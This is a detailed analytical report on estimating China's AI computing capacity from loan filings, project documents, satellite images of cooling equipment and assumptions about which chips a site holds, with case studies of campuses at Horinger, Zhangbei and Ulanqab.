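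Loan records can reveal chips that a company has already bought. The Straits Times' *Restricted Nvidia chips found at firms in China linked to Alice Huang* (2026), a New York Times investigation, describes how reporters searched hundreds of pages of filings at China's central bank, in which companies listed servers as collateral for loans. The filings did not name Nvidia, but they included serial numbers. The reporters looked these up on the websites of the manufacturers Super Micro and Gigabyte and identified nearly 400 servers with advanced Nvidia chips at companies in Inner Mongolia, Shanghai and Anhui. Most held H100s or H200s, and 28 held the newer Blackwell chips, which the United States does not allow Nvidia to sell to China.

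This is much stronger evidence than a plan, because a lender wants collateral that exists, but it covers only a small part of the computing capacity. At the usual eight chips per server, 400 servers hold about 3,200 chips. The method finds only servers that someone has borrowed against, and the borrower's address may not be the data center's.

When a building is finished, the developer submits a completion filing to the local construction authority. One such filing helped to date Building 2 at Huawei's Horinger campus. Satellite images from 7 June 2026 showed that the building was structurally complete but still had construction equipment around it. By 18 August there was little activity. In September, the local government announced that the building's completion filing had gone through around 23 September. Epoch AI took this as the date of structural completion, added three months for the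 installation of AI servers, and estimated that the building would be running by 22 December.

An analyst counting three months from the June image would have expected the building to open in early September. The notice moved that estimate by more than three months, and one building can change the campus's total by a fifth or more. But the three months allowed for installation are an assumption. If Huawei was short of chips, the building could stand empty for much longer and the filing would still be valid.

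### What companies disclose

Listed companies must disclose large projects to investors, and they often do so early. In April 2026 the solar company Jinko Power announced a computing center in Zhongwei. Yicai's *China's Jinko Power Surges After Revealing USD3.6 Billion Green Computing Center Plan* (2026) reports that this is Jinko's first such investment and that the company plans to rent out cabinets and provide support services. Jinko did not disclose where the electricity would come from, although the city government promised to help it obtain solar project quotas and access to power.

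The investment figure is a poor guide to size. Epoch AI assumes that each gigawatt of IT power costs $38 billion, of which $12 billion is for the land, building and utilities and the rest is for servers and networks. At those rates, $3.6 billion would pay for about 95 MW with the servers included or 300 MW without them. A landlord that rents out cabinets may well leave the servers to its customers, so the higher figure seems more likely. The capacity could be higher still if construction is cheaper in Ningxia, or lower if part of the money is for solar panels.

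Signing ceremonies can be good evidence of timing. VNET announced its agreement with the Ulanqab city government in late March 2024, and satellite images show that workers began clearing the land that month. Epoch AI estimates that the first building was running by July 2025, about 15 months later. But Envision had not broken ground 11 months after its project filing, so analysts can't assume a standard delay between the first announcement and the start of construction.

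VNET has also described the campus as suited to large language models and to training. The buildings therefore probably hold AI chips, but the description does not identify the tenant, and Epoch AI's suggestion that ByteDance owns the chips is still speculative. State media often report such projects in more detail than the company does, but several articles with the same figure may all rely on one source.

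### The Xinjiang and Qinghai plans

In *China wants to use 115,000 banned Nvidia chips to fulfil its AI ambitions*, published in July 2025, Bloomberg analyzed investment approvals, tender documents and company filings from western China together and found plans to install more than 115,000 Nvidia chips in some three dozen data centers. According to The Asia Business Daily's *China Secures 115,000 Nvidia AI Chips to Build Data Centers*, local governments in Xinjiang and Qinghai had approved 39 projects in the last quarter of 2024, and all the companies had named Nvidia's H100 and H200 in their investment plans. At the time, buying either chip for use in China legally required an American license, and Washington had issued none.

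The documents show where the chips were supposed to go. Tom's Hardware's *China plans 39 AI data centers with 115,000 restricted Nvidia Hopper GPUs* puts about 70 percent of the planned capacity in Yiwu, a county in eastern Xinjiang. That would be roughly 80,500 chips, which would need about 113 MW of IT power. The projects required more than 14,000 servers in all. One investor, the energy company Nyocor, planned 625 servers with 5,000 H100s, starting with 250 servers and 2,000 chips.

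Bloomberg found construction under way in Yiwu, in an area with a large solar power tower. Its reporters asked eight data center operators there for interviews, but some did not answer, some refused, and others agreed and then canceled at short notice. According to RCR Wireless' *China aims to deploy 115,000 Nvidia AI GPUs*, at least seven of the 39 projects were under construction or had won tenders for AI computing services by June 2025. The other 32 may only have been approved.

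The plans for Xinjiang called for 115,000 banned chips, but no one established that the chips were there. The companies did not explain in their documents how they would get them, and Bloomberg found no evidence that China had amassed that many or could do so. People familiar with American investigations had not known about the Xinjiang projects. They believed that there were banned chips in China, but they knew of no smuggling network that could deliver more than 100,000 to one place. Two senior Biden administration officials estimated that there were about 25,000 in the whole country, less than a quarter of the number in the plans.

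The documents are good evidence that developers wanted these chips and that local officials would approve projects that depended on them, but weak evidence of how many chips are in Xinjiang. A developer who wanted cheap land and electricity had a strong incentive to name the best chip available, and could buy something else later. Some of the plans may have become easier to carry out legally because President Trump decided in December 2025 to allow sales of the H200 to China, though the H100 is still banned.

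News coverage can blur the distinction between planning to acquire chips and having acquired them. The Asia Business Daily ran a headline that China "secures" 115,000 chips, but its article treated how China would secure them as unresolved.

### Adding up the announcements

Mistakes of this kind become serious when an analyst adds up a few hundred projects. Some projects never go ahead, but their announcements stay online with no notice of withdrawal. Others appear several times. Envision's campus, for example, has had a project filing, two environmental forms and an opening ceremony, under at least two names. Some projects also belong to larger plans. VNET's Ulanqab campus is part of a company plan for 10 GW in three clusters by 2036, so an analyst who added both would count the campus twice. Project codes help identify duplicates, but press reports rarely include them.

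Phased construction is probably the most common source of error. Nyocor's 5,000 chips and Envision's 480 MW are totals for several phases, and an investment figure may cover a decade of construction. An analyst who uses the total for a site whose first building has just opened will count planned capacity as built, even if the documents are accurate.

*China's AI Infrastructure Surge* (2025), by the intelligence company Strider and the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), an American think tank, is the most ambitious attempt to list the projects from public sources. Strider and SCSP identified 207 AI data centers that belonged to Chinese organizations and were publicly known before March 2025. They classed 101 as announced, with a combined capacity of more than 395 EFLOPS, and 106 as operational, with more than 350 EFLOPS. The headline total was more than 750 EFLOPS.

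For projects with several phases, Strider and SCSP counted the maximum planned capacity in that total, and they noted that many would take five to ten years to reach it. The total is therefore not a measure of China's computing capacity in 2025, and Strider and SCSP don't present it as one. They also classed a site as operational if any part of it was open, so the 350 EFLOPS for operational sites includes an unknown amount of capacity that did not exist yet. Two of the 207 sites are outside China, in Jakarta and in Pasig in the Philippines.

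The figures also mix different precisions, because many sources did not specify which one they used. Strider and SCSP suggest that a site's computing capacity is about twice as high in 16-bit arithmetic as in 32-bit. For an H100 it can be about fifteen times as high, so a few large sites recorded at the wrong precision could badly distort the total.

The inventory may still be too small. Strider and SCSP cite a Chinese analyst who counted more than 250 AI computing centers that developers had begun or finished by mid-2024. Their own list has 207, and they have no capacity figure for at least 23 of those. They also cite an estimate by the research firm IDC and the server maker Inspur that China had 725 EFLOPS of intelligent computing in 16-bit arithmetic. If that estimate is about right, the operational sites on the list had less than half of that capacity, even counting their unbuilt phases.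 One likely reason is that Strider looked for sites that Chinese sources described as "intelligent computing centers" or "supercomputing centers", and a large internet company may call its building a data center or not describe it at all.

Strider's list is more useful for investigating individual sites than for measuring capacity. Strider recorded each site's name, address, status, dates and owners where it could, which are the details someone needs to order a satellite image or look for an environmental form. But the number of sites in a province is a poor guide to its importance. Inner Mongolia, which led the country in AI computing by mid-2025, is not among the ten regions with the most sites on the list.

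## Finding a site by satellite and estimating its power

Satellite images can show how much of a data center planned in project documents has been built. *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, a Federation of American Scientists guide to reading such images, gives an example from the United Arab Emirates. On 21 April 2025, the developer Khazna announced that the steel structures of its Ajman data center were complete. But an image from 3 April shows that builders had not yet laid all the foundations, and the steelwork was only nearing completion in August. A sharp image of Envision's campus in Ulanqab would do much to settle how much of the 2 GW has been built.

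Epoch AI has published a method for estimating a site's power from satellite images and has applied it to campuses at Horinger, Zhangbei and Ulanqab. The Federation's guide covers much of the same material, but its author also worked on Epoch AI's project, so agreement between the two is not independent confirmation.

### From a district to a building

An analyst starts with the smallest area that the documents support. Commercial images cost from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometer, according to the Federation of American Scientists. At the lowest price, one pass over the 13 cities that contain clusters would cost about $4.5 million. Zhangbei County alone would cost about $60,000, and an industrial park of 20 square kilometers would cost $300. Governments with their own satellites don't pay these prices, but a short list of places still saves their analysts time examining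 the images.

The next step is to scan the district for cleared land in free Sentinel-2 images. Each pixel is ten meters across, which is too coarse to show equipment, but fresh earth and large new roofs stand out, and the images are frequent enough to show roughly when they appeared. Epoch AI found an Amazon site in Mississippi in much this way. It had read that Amazon had data centers in Madison County, so it searched the county on Google Earth, noticed a large patch of cleared land, and compared the buildings there with a known Amazon data center in Indiana. Clearing was even more conspicuous at Horinger, where builders demolished villages to make room.

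Free maps are less dependable in China. In a student mapping project, *Beijing-Zhangjiakou, CN*, Berka, John and Flores Soto (2026) found misaligned streets on Google's maps of the Zhangjiakou area and blurred patches around data centers. Baidu's maps often had more accurate positions but little information about particular sites. Buying an image directly should avoid most of these problems.

An analyst who has found a promising building then buys a high-resolution image. Pixels of 50 centimeters are enough to identify most of the equipment outside a data center, but counting the fans on a cooling unit takes 30 centimeters or better. Older images are easier to obtain than new ones. A single image can cost several thousand dollars, so analysts outside government work with few of them. Epoch AI has seven high-resolution images of Huawei's Horinger campus, four of VNET's campus in Ulanqab and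 two of Alibaba's in Zhangbei. Analysts can only estimate the date of anything that happened between two images.

Three kinds of equipment together distinguish a modern AI data center from a warehouse or factory:

- Cooling units are rectangular boxes with fans on top, on the roof or beside the building.
- Backup generators are plain boxes without fans, in neat rows close to the main hall.
- The substation connects the site to the grid. In the United States it is usually an open gray lot full of electrical equipment. Chinese builders often put it inside a rectangular building, so the cables coming out may be the only clue.

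A large building with nothing but truck bays around its edges is probably a warehouse.

The roofs on the Chinese substations hide the transformers, which analysts could otherwise use to estimate capacity. At the Colossus data center in Memphis, the Federation's author compared a substation of unknown capacity with a neighbor of about the same size that was due to supply 150 MW, and inferred that the first could also supply about 150 MW. Announcements from the local utility supported this. To get the same information about a covered Chinese substation, an analyst would need a document such as Envision's environmental form.

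The Federation doubts that anyone could reliably find data centers from images alone without knowing roughly where to look. Small ones are even harder to find. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a paper on enforcing international AI agreements, a site with 1,000 H100-equivalents draws about 1 MW. Large hospitals and cold-storage warehouses also use electricity continuously at about this scale, and nothing about the power supply would reveal the chips. Underground and undersea data centers pose a separate problem.

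### From fans to megawatts

Almost all the electricity that computers use turns into heat, so a building can run only as many of them as its cooling equipment can handle. Epoch AI uses this to estimate IT power:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of cooling units ÷ cooling overhead

The analyst counts the cooling units and estimates the capacity of each from its type, the number and diameter of its fans, and the floor space it takes up. Epoch AI worked out how these features relate to capacity from the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. The cooling overhead corrects for heat from lighting and power supplies, which the same equipment also removes.

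For example, the Google building in Omaha has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. The model estimates a capacity of about 30 MW per tower, or 210.5 MW in all. Epoch AI assumes that cooling capacity lies somewhere between the power of the computers and the power of the whole facility. For companies like Google, it also assumes that, at full capacity, the whole facility needs 1.2 times as much power as the computers. The building's computers would then need between about 175 and 210 MW. The choice of this overhead therefore affects the estimate fairly little, and an error in the capacity of each tower would affect it much more.

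Manufacturers' specifications suggest that such mistakes could be large, with a unit's real capacity anywhere from half to twice what the model predicts, depending on how the operator runs it. Epoch AI has not seen errors that big in practice. It obtained the true cooling capacity in two cases, one of them in Omaha, and the model was almost exactly right in both. Where it had another figure for comparison, such as an estimate based on the number of chips, the model gave between 77 and 118 percent of that figure. But Epoch AI had adjusted the model using these same comparisons, so the fit looks better than it would on new sites.

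Its more cautious estimate is that 80 percent of IT power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. If a site's estimate were 100 MW, there would then be an 80 percent chance that its true power is between 71 and 140 MW.

Errors can be much larger if the analyst misidentifies the type of cooling. When Epoch AI first analyzed Microsoft's Fairwater data center in Wisconsin, it mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated the site's power at 1.5 GW. A cooling tower evaporates water, so it can remove far more heat per fan than equipment that only blows air. Epoch AI noticed the error because 1.5 GW was unrealistic for a building of that size. It might have missed a 50 percent overestimate.

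The model can also miss capacity altogether. Amazon's standard data centers have no obvious fans outside but can hold tens of thousands of AI chips. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as chips use more power, and most AI data centers already have cooling equipment outside.

Chinese sites may be harder to measure than American ones. Epoch AI's database launched with 13 data centers, all in the United States, and the checks explained in most detail in *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) are on American buildings. According to Xinhua, data centers in Inner Mongolia use closed cooling towers and waterless air conditioning with refrigerant pumps. VNET's center in Ulanqab cools its servers directly with outside air for nearly ten months of the year and uses water sprays only on the hottest days. The cooling equipment must still handle summer heat, so counting it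 makes sense, but an analyst used to American roofs could easily misidentify some of it. The factor of 1.4 may therefore be somewhat optimistic for China.

### Huawei's Horinger campus

Huawei's campus has West, South and North zones, and land clearing began in all three in October 2023. The buildings are three stories high and nearly identical, so an analyst who measured only their size would estimate about the same power for each. But their cooling equipment differs a great deal. In an image from 18 August 2026, one building in the North zone has three cooling towers and several small chillers, and another has no discernible cooling. Two buildings in the South zone have many more towers and chillers on their roofs.

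Cottier and Bye left the North zone out of their estimate because its buildings could not remove enough heat for modern AI servers, which tend to be more than ten times as power-dense as the industry average. Huawei may not have finished the buildings, but the cooling units had not changed for at least six months.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) is more pessimistic and rates satellite images as unlikely to distinguish AI data centers from others. Horinger seems to be a partial exception. Dense cooling shows only that the computers use a lot of power, which could in principle be for something other than AI. But Huawei's documents indicate that the campus has servers designed mainly for large AI models, and the cooling equipment is good evidence of which buildings hold them.

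Four finished buildings have dense cooling, two in the South zone and two in the West. Cottier and Bye estimate their combined IT power at 286 MW. If the factor of 1.4 applies to the whole campus, the likely range is about 204 to 400 MW. Errors in the four estimates may not cancel out, because an analyst who misjudged one type of cooling unit would repeat the mistake on every roof with that type.

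Only about 170 MW of this was operational in August 2026, according to Epoch AI's entry for the campus. This is partly because one of the four buildings was not yet running. Epoch AI also multiplies each building's capacity by about 76 percent, the reported rack occupancy for Horinger New Area. The three running buildings have enough cooling for about 224 MW of computers, which this adjustment reduces to 170 MW. The table gives the figures after this reduction.

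| Building | Zone | Judged operational from | IT power counted | Basis for the date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | West | 11 June 2025 | 42 MW | Finished exterior, moving fans |
| 4 | South | 12 May 2026 | 45 MW | Finished exterior, moving fans, parked cars |
| 5 | South | 18 August 2026 | 83 MW | Finished exterior, moving fans |
| 2 | West | 22 December 2026 (forecast) | 46 MW | Completion filing plus three months |
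| 6 | South | 17 February 2028 (forecast) | 135 MW | Construction times of similar buildings |

The occupancy rate is a rough correction because it is an average for a district full of other companies' data centers, and Huawei's AI buildings could be fuller or emptier. If every rack were in use, the campus's operational power would be about 54 MW higher, more than Epoch AI counts for all of Building 1. The rate is also based on racks, while the estimate is in megawatts, and a rack of AI servers can use many times more power than a rack of ordinary servers.

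Building 5's estimated power is almost as high as that of Buildings 1 and 4 combined, although all three look much the same apart from their cooling. Multiplying the number of buildings by a typical power per building would therefore give a poor estimate, even on a campus as uniform as this one.

The forecast for Building 6 is much weaker than the other figures because there was no finished cooling equipment to count. Epoch AI started from a report that the building could support 100,000 of Huawei's AI chips, then reduced that number to account for occupancy. It based the opening date on earlier buildings at Horinger, which took about two years after work on the shell began, and on a similar building at Huawei's Wuhu campus, which took an estimated 550 days. According to another report, the campus will eventually grow to as many as 50 buildings, but in August 2026 Building 6 was the only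 new one under construction.

### Signs that a building is running

A finished building may still be empty, so analysts look for signs that its cooling is on. One is a visible cloud of condensed water vapor above a cooling tower, which Epoch AI saw at Building 1 in March 2026. Another is a colored smudge around a fan, which Cottier and Bye call a ghost. It appears because a satellite camera records different colors at slightly different moments, and the fan's blades move in between. Cars parked outside suggest that staff have moved in, but they would be weak evidence on their own.

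Analysts also have to judge how many signs are enough to show that a data center is operating. Epoch AI's *Meta Eagle Mountain* treats moving fans as strong evidence because there were many of them and cars were parked at the entrances. Epoch AI's *Meta Huntsville* counts zero power for a data center that was still under construction, though a few of its fans were moving. Builders may well have been testing the equipment.

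Missing signs of activity are harder to interpret. In March 2026, Building 4 at Horinger had its cooling towers but no visible vapor, and a crane still stood over it. Epoch AI concluded that it was not yet running at full capacity. By 12 May the fans were moving and cars were parked in front, so Epoch AI counted the whole building from that day. Some of its servers may have been running weeks earlier, and others may have arrived later.

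Heat would be a better guide to how much of a site is in use. When a thermal drone flew over Microsoft's Wisconsin campus on 20 August 2026, only some sections of one hall's cooling equipment were warm, according to the analytics company SynMax. The hall was therefore probably running at partial load. A foreign analyst is unlikely to get permission to fly a drone over a Chinese data center, but thermal satellites could provide similar, less detailed evidence. SatVu, which sells such images, reports that active chillers and transformers can be told apart from dormant ones in one of its images of an American data center. The company launched a satellite in March 2026 with a resolution of up to 3.5 meters, enough to distinguish large pieces of equipment but not individual fans.

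### Alibaba's Zhangbei campus

Construction at Alibaba's Zhangbei campus was visible by May 2024. According to Epoch AI's *Alibaba Zhangbei*, an image from September 2025 shows new chillers on Buildings 1 to 3 and a large substation connected to transmission lines. Epoch AI inferred from this that the three buildings were running, with 85 MW of IT power.

By late December the chillers on Buildings 4 to 6 also looked complete, but snow lay in some of the fan openings on Buildings 4 and 5. A working chiller blows out warm air that would have melted the snow, so those chillers were off. Epoch AI took the openings without snow as a sign that other chillers were on.

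The snow is good evidence of which chillers were running that day, but weaker evidence of how heavily the buildings were used. Designers size cooling for the hottest days of the year, so in December a building at Zhangbei might need only a few of its chillers even if it were full of servers. The campus could therefore have been busier than the snow suggests.

Epoch AI's current figure for the campus, by contrast, counts Buildings 4 to 6 as operational from 3 January 2026, less than two weeks after the snow. This doubles the total to 169 MW. The latest high-resolution image is still the one from December, so half of that power is an unconfirmed forecast. The entry also lists the type of cooling as unknown, so the error could be larger than usual. An image taken on a hot summer afternoon, when the chillers are working hardest, would be a good test of the estimate.

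The power estimate has been stable, but Epoch AI has cut its estimate of the computing capacity of the first 85 MW from 66,000 H100e to 16,000, which shows how much the capacity estimate depends on the conversion from megawatts to chips.

### VNET's Ulanqab campus

Epoch AI's timeline for VNET's campus depends much more on an assumption about how long server installation takes. An image from February 2025 shows five buildings with chillers in place but no finished roof. Building 1 was structurally complete in April. Epoch AI allowed three months for installing the servers, so it counted the building's 38 MW from July. It dated the others the same way, with Buildings 2 and 5 bringing the total to 171 MW in November and Building 4 bringing it to 221 MW in December. The timeline mentions no vapor, moving fans or parked cars.

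The three-month assumption fits two of the buildings at Horinger fairly well. Building 5 was almost finished on 12 May 2026 and running by 18 August, and Building 1 was complete by late February 2025 and running by June. Building 4 was also structurally complete in February 2025, except for several cooling towers, but Epoch AI didn't judge it operational until May 2026. An analyst who overlooked the missing towers and added three months would have estimated a start date about a year too early.

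VNET has more reason than Huawei to hurry because it earns rent only when customers move in, but customers may take time to fill a building. VNET (2026) reported that customers were using 744 MW, or 74 percent, of the 1,007 MW of wholesale capacity it had in service across the company at the end of June. If the share was the same in Ulanqab, customers were using about 163 of the 221 MW there. In its entry for this campus, Epoch AI does not mention a reduction like the one it applied at Horinger.

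The city's electricity use also suggests a figure below 221 MW. At a PUE of 1.2, a campus whose computers draw 221 MW would draw about 265 MW in total. That is more than a quarter of the average of about 920 MW that Ulanqab's data centers together drew in the first half of 2026. Such a share is possible for one of the largest campuses in China, but it would be large for one site among more than thirty.

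Epoch AI expects the campus to reach 700 MW with nine buildings by late 2027 or early 2028. To reach that, the five buildings still to open would have to average about 96 MW, compared with 55 MW for the four already counted. Work on them has also been slower. Builders cleared the western part of the site in late 2024, but none of its four buildings was structurally complete by mid-2026. Building 9 was the closest, and in May it had all its chillers and lacked only a roof. It is better to treat 700 MW as planned capacity until images show cooling equipment on the other unopened buildings.

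### What planning adds to the picture

State planning narrows the area to scan, and large campuses are easy to spot in the right image. Local officials have also published an occupancy rate and a completion notice that Epoch AI used in its estimates.

Standard designs also help analysts assess sites. Huawei's repeated building designs made the lack of cooling in the North zone obvious, and its Wuhu campus provided a basis for estimating construction time at Horinger. According to Everlyn and colleagues, modular data centers are standard practice across China, so an analyst who has studied one site may recognize the next more quickly. Companies would probably reuse their designs without a national plan, as Amazon does in the United States, but the plan encourages them to build at a scale that makes reusing designs worthwhile.

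Fast construction can make power estimates based on satellite images outdated. Everlyn and colleagues report that Chinese builders routinely deliver 100 MW in less than 12 months. When Epoch AI updated its VNET entry at the end of October 2026, its latest high-resolution image was from early May. Builders working at that pace could have completed half of a 100 MW data center in the nearly six months after the image was taken.

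Another problem is that it is often unclear which buildings in a shared park belong to which company. Horinger New Area has 62 computing centers, according to The Next Web, and a visitor can drive past the thirty-odd centers in Ulanqab's Chahar zone in ten minutes, according to Yicai Global's *Ulanqab Turns Into China's Top AI Data Center Hub*. An analyst can assign a building to the wrong company, or credit a campus with a substation that serves its neighbor.

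For example, Xinhua reports that the first phase of VNET's 73-hectare computing cluster in Ulanqab has been running since October 2024. But no building on the campus that Epoch AI tracks had a finished roof in February 2025. Xinhua may have the date wrong, but it seems more likely that VNET has another site in the city. Xinhua's article includes drone photographs from 10 September 2026 of one VNET center and of another under construction. Comparing the roofs and roads in them with satellite images might show which campus is which.

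Even a correct match may identify only the building's owner, because satellite images can't show whose servers are inside. Everlyn and colleagues estimate that ByteDance occupies about a fifth of the data center capacity in China and rents nearly all of it from other companies.

Parks outside China can be crowded too. While looking for one of Meta's data centers in a business park in Ohio, Epoch AI came across sites belonging to Amazon and Microsoft. Finding several companies in one image helps an analyst who wants to know a country's total capacity, but the image may be of little use to an official who needs to know whether a particular company has restricted chips, unless there is also a lease or a purchase record.

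## Working out which chips a site holds

Power is a poor guide to computing capacity unless an analyst also knows which chips a site holds. Alibaba's campus at Zhangbei and Huawei's at Horinger have almost the same IT power, 169 and 170 MW, but Epoch AI estimates 32,000 H100e at Zhangbei and 81,000 at Horinger. VNET's campus in Ulanqab has 221 MW and an estimated 123,000 H100e. That works out at about 190 H100e per megawatt at Zhangbei, 480 at Horinger and 560 at VNET's campus. The differences come from assumptions about the chips, which satellite images can't show.

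### From megawatts to computing

To estimate a site's computing capacity, an analyst divides its IT power by the power each chip needs, then multiplies that number of chips by each chip's speed in H100 equivalents (H100e). According to ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, Epoch AI compares chips by their peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic.

For Zhangbei, Epoch AI assumes the H20, which Nvidia designed to stay within American export limits. It has about 15 percent of an H100's peak speed, so 32,000 H100e would take about 213,000 H20s, each drawing about 0.8 kW. For Horinger, Epoch AI assumes mostly Huawei's Ascend 910C, which needs about twice as much power as an H20 but is five times as fast.

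The table shows what 170 MW would provide with different chips. The power per chip for the H20 and the Ascend chips follows from Epoch AI's entries. The H100 figure uses 1.4 kW per chip, and the figure for Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips (the B200 and B300) assumes about 2 kW.

| Chip | H100e per chip | H100e per MW | H100e in 170 MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 0.15 | 190 | 32,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | 0.5 | 270 | 47,000 |
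| Ascend 910C | 0.76 | 480–560 | 81,000–95,000 |
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 1 | 710 | 121,000 |
| Nvidia B200 or B300 | 2.5 | 1,250 | 213,000 |

The highest total is almost seven times the lowest, yet the cooling equipment on the roof could look the same in every case. Epoch AI's cooling model usually estimates power to within a factor of 1.4, so misidentifying the chip can easily cause a larger error than miscounting the fans. This would explain why Epoch AI cut its estimate for Zhangbei so much. The original figure was about 780 H100e per megawatt, close to what H100s would give, while the current one assumes H20s.

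The VNET estimate could be wrong in the same way. Epoch AI based it on Huawei's 910C, partly because of which chips were available when the buildings opened. If the campus does use the 910C, it holds about 162,000 of them. But ByteDance, which may own the chips, also likes those of Huawei's rival Cambricon, according to *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), an analysis by the research firm SemiAnalysis. If the campus held H20s instead, it would have only about 42,000 H100e.

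A single customer is also unlikely to have obtained so many 910Cs in time. Epoch AI counts all four buildings as running by December 2025, so if chips take four months to go from sale to use, Huawei must have sold them by August. Patel and colleagues estimated that Huawei would ship 653,000 910Cs in 2025, or about 435,000 by the end of August if it shipped them at an even pace. VNET's campus would have needed more than a third of those. That is possible, but a mix of chips seems more likely.

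Epoch AI's entries differ somewhat in power per chip, even for the same chip. It estimates that the two newest running buildings at Horinger hold only 910Cs, at about 1.6 kW per chip, while its figure for VNET's campus implies 1.4 kW. This difference accounts for most of the gap between 480 and 560 H100e per megawatt.

### What the H100 yardstick leaves out

A newer chip doesn't always provide more H100e. The Ascend 950DT, which Huawei planned to launch at the end of 2026, has about half the 8-bit performance of an H100, which is less than the older 910C has. In its study of Huawei's chip plans, Epoch AI suggests that Huawei made the processor smaller because too many large ones are defective when manufactured.

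But the 950 series has built-in support for FP8, the 8-bit floating-point format in which DeepSeek trains its models. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* explains that the 910C lacks this support, so DeepSeek converts finished models to 8-bit whole numbers to run them on it. For training, a 910C would probably have to use 16-bit arithmetic, at about half the speed. A developer who wanted to train in FP8 might therefore get no more from Horinger than from about 40,000 H100s.

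Ranking sites by memory speed can change their order. When a model answers users, the chip often spends more time waiting for data from memory than calculating, so memory speed can matter more than peak computing speed. An H20's memory can move about 4 terabytes a second and a 910C's about 3.2. If Epoch AI is right about the chips, Zhangbei's total memory speed is about two and a half times Horinger's, although it has less than half as many H100e. H100e may therefore be the wrong measure for a government that wants to know how many users a site could serve.

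### The chip count at Horinger

Cottier and Bye had better evidence for guessing the chips at Horinger, because Huawei owns the campus and makes its own AI chips. They assumed that each building's racks held the mix of Ascend chips Huawei was selling four months before the building started running, which allows time for delivery and installation. They estimated mostly 910Cs with some older 910Bs for Building 1, which was running by June 2025, and only 910Cs for the other buildings. The sales figures are Epoch AI estimates, because Huawei doesn't publish how many AI chips it sells.

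The result is about 105,000 910Cs and 8,000 910Bs in operation. At 0.76 H100e each, the 910Cs provide about 80,000 of the 81,000 H100e. The 0.76 comes from Huawei's disclosures, and another published figure agrees with it fairly well. According to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue*, Huawei's CloudMatrix system links 384 Ascend chips and delivers roughly 300 PFLOPS. That is about 0.78 PFLOPS per chip, while an H100 delivers about 1 PFLOPS in 16-bit arithmetic.

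Cottier and Bye give a 90 percent range of 36,000 to 141,000 H100e, an almost fourfold spread. Errors in the power estimate explain only part of that spread. The estimate is accurate to within a factor of 1.4 at 80 percent confidence, or about 1.5 at 90 percent if the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. That alone would give a range of about 53,000 to 125,000 H100e. Changing one input at a time suggests where the rest could come from.

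| Change to the estimate | H100e at Horinger |
|---|---|
| No change | 81,000 |
| IT power lower or higher by a factor of 1.4 | 58,000 or 113,000 |
| Racks half full, or completely full, instead of 76 percent | 53,000 or 107,000 |
| Power per chip as at VNET's campus | 95,000 |
| Ascend 950 chips in Building 5 | 64,000 |

Occupancy matters about as much as power, and the evidence for it is weaker. A reporter who visited and saw how many racks held equipment might improve the estimate more than another satellite image would.

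The four-month lag matters most for the newest buildings. Building 5 was running by August 2026, so its chips would have left Huawei around April. Huawei was already mass-producing the Ascend 950PR in the first quarter of that year. The 950PR has the same processor as the 950DT but slower memory. If Huawei supplied its own campus faster than it supplied other customers, some of the chips in Building 5 could be 950PRs. A different lag would change little for Building 1, because the 910C combines two processors of the kind in the 910B and so has roughly twice the speed for roughly twice the power.

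The forecast for Building 2 looks too high for a similar reason. Epoch AI expects it to add 23,000 H100e in December 2026, all from 910Cs that Huawei would have sold around August. *Huawei's Ascend 910C sold out in China* (Liang, 2026) reports that the chip had sold out in China by then. Huawei may have set some aside for itself, but if it used 950s instead, the building would add only about 13,000 H100e.

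### Chinese limits on foreign chips

Government rules can help narrow down which chips a site holds. In November 2025 two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that new data centers with any state funding had to use only Chinese AI chips (Free Malaysia Today, *China bans foreign AI chips from state-funded data centres*, 2025). Regulators had ordered projects less than 30 percent complete to remove any foreign chips or cancel plans to buy them, and would decide on more advanced projects case by case. One private company in a northwestern province put its data center on hold before breaking ground because it had planned to use Nvidia chips.

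Most Chinese data centers have received some state funding, so the rule could cover a large share of new sites. But an analyst can't look up the rule. Reuters' sources didn't identify the regulators behind it, and it was unclear whether the rule applied nationwide.

The rule is also hard to apply to a real campus. A company from the state-owned Shandong Hi-Speed group took part in the signing ceremony for VNET's Ulanqab campus, so the project may have received state money. The four buildings that Epoch AI counts as running were structurally complete by September 2025, so regulators would have handled them case by case. The western buildings were at an earlier stage, but regulators might treat the whole campus as one project.

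Even where the rule clearly applies, many different chips count as Chinese. On 26 May 2026, two state evaluation centers published a list of nine AI chips, from seven makers including Huawei and Alibaba, that had passed a security review. DIGITIMES's *China clears 9 domestic AI chips for state procurement* describes the list as an extension of the procurement policy to AI. *China Debuts First AI Chip Security List, Naming Huawei and Alibaba* (Li, 2026) reports that Cambricon and Kunlunxin are not on it.

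A chip's absence from the list doesn't rule it out. Tom's Hardware cites an anonymous source who said that companies can choose whether to submit their chips, and Cambricon was on a separate state procurement list in December 2025. Cambricon aims to ship 500,000 AI chips in 2026, a third of what Epoch AI expects from Huawei. An analyst who assumed that every state-backed building holds Huawei's Ascend chips would therefore be wrong fairly often.

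### Nvidia's brief return

President Trump decided in December 2025 to allow H200 sales to China. By May 2026 Nvidia had orders but had not yet shipped any of the chips, according to Tom's Hardware, because the two governments' rules conflicted. The US government required Chinese buyers to use the chips inside China, while the Chinese government had told its technology companies to keep Nvidia hardware for their operations abroad.

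Beijing then relented for a few buyers. ByteDance and Tencent received the first H200s in August (Tom's Hardware, *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*). Each company's American license reportedly covers up to 100,000 chips, but most must stay outside the mainland (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*).

In late August Nvidia still expected no data center revenue from China, but it then sold China $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper chips (the generation that includes the H100 and H200) in its third quarter. It later stopped shipping them, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026).

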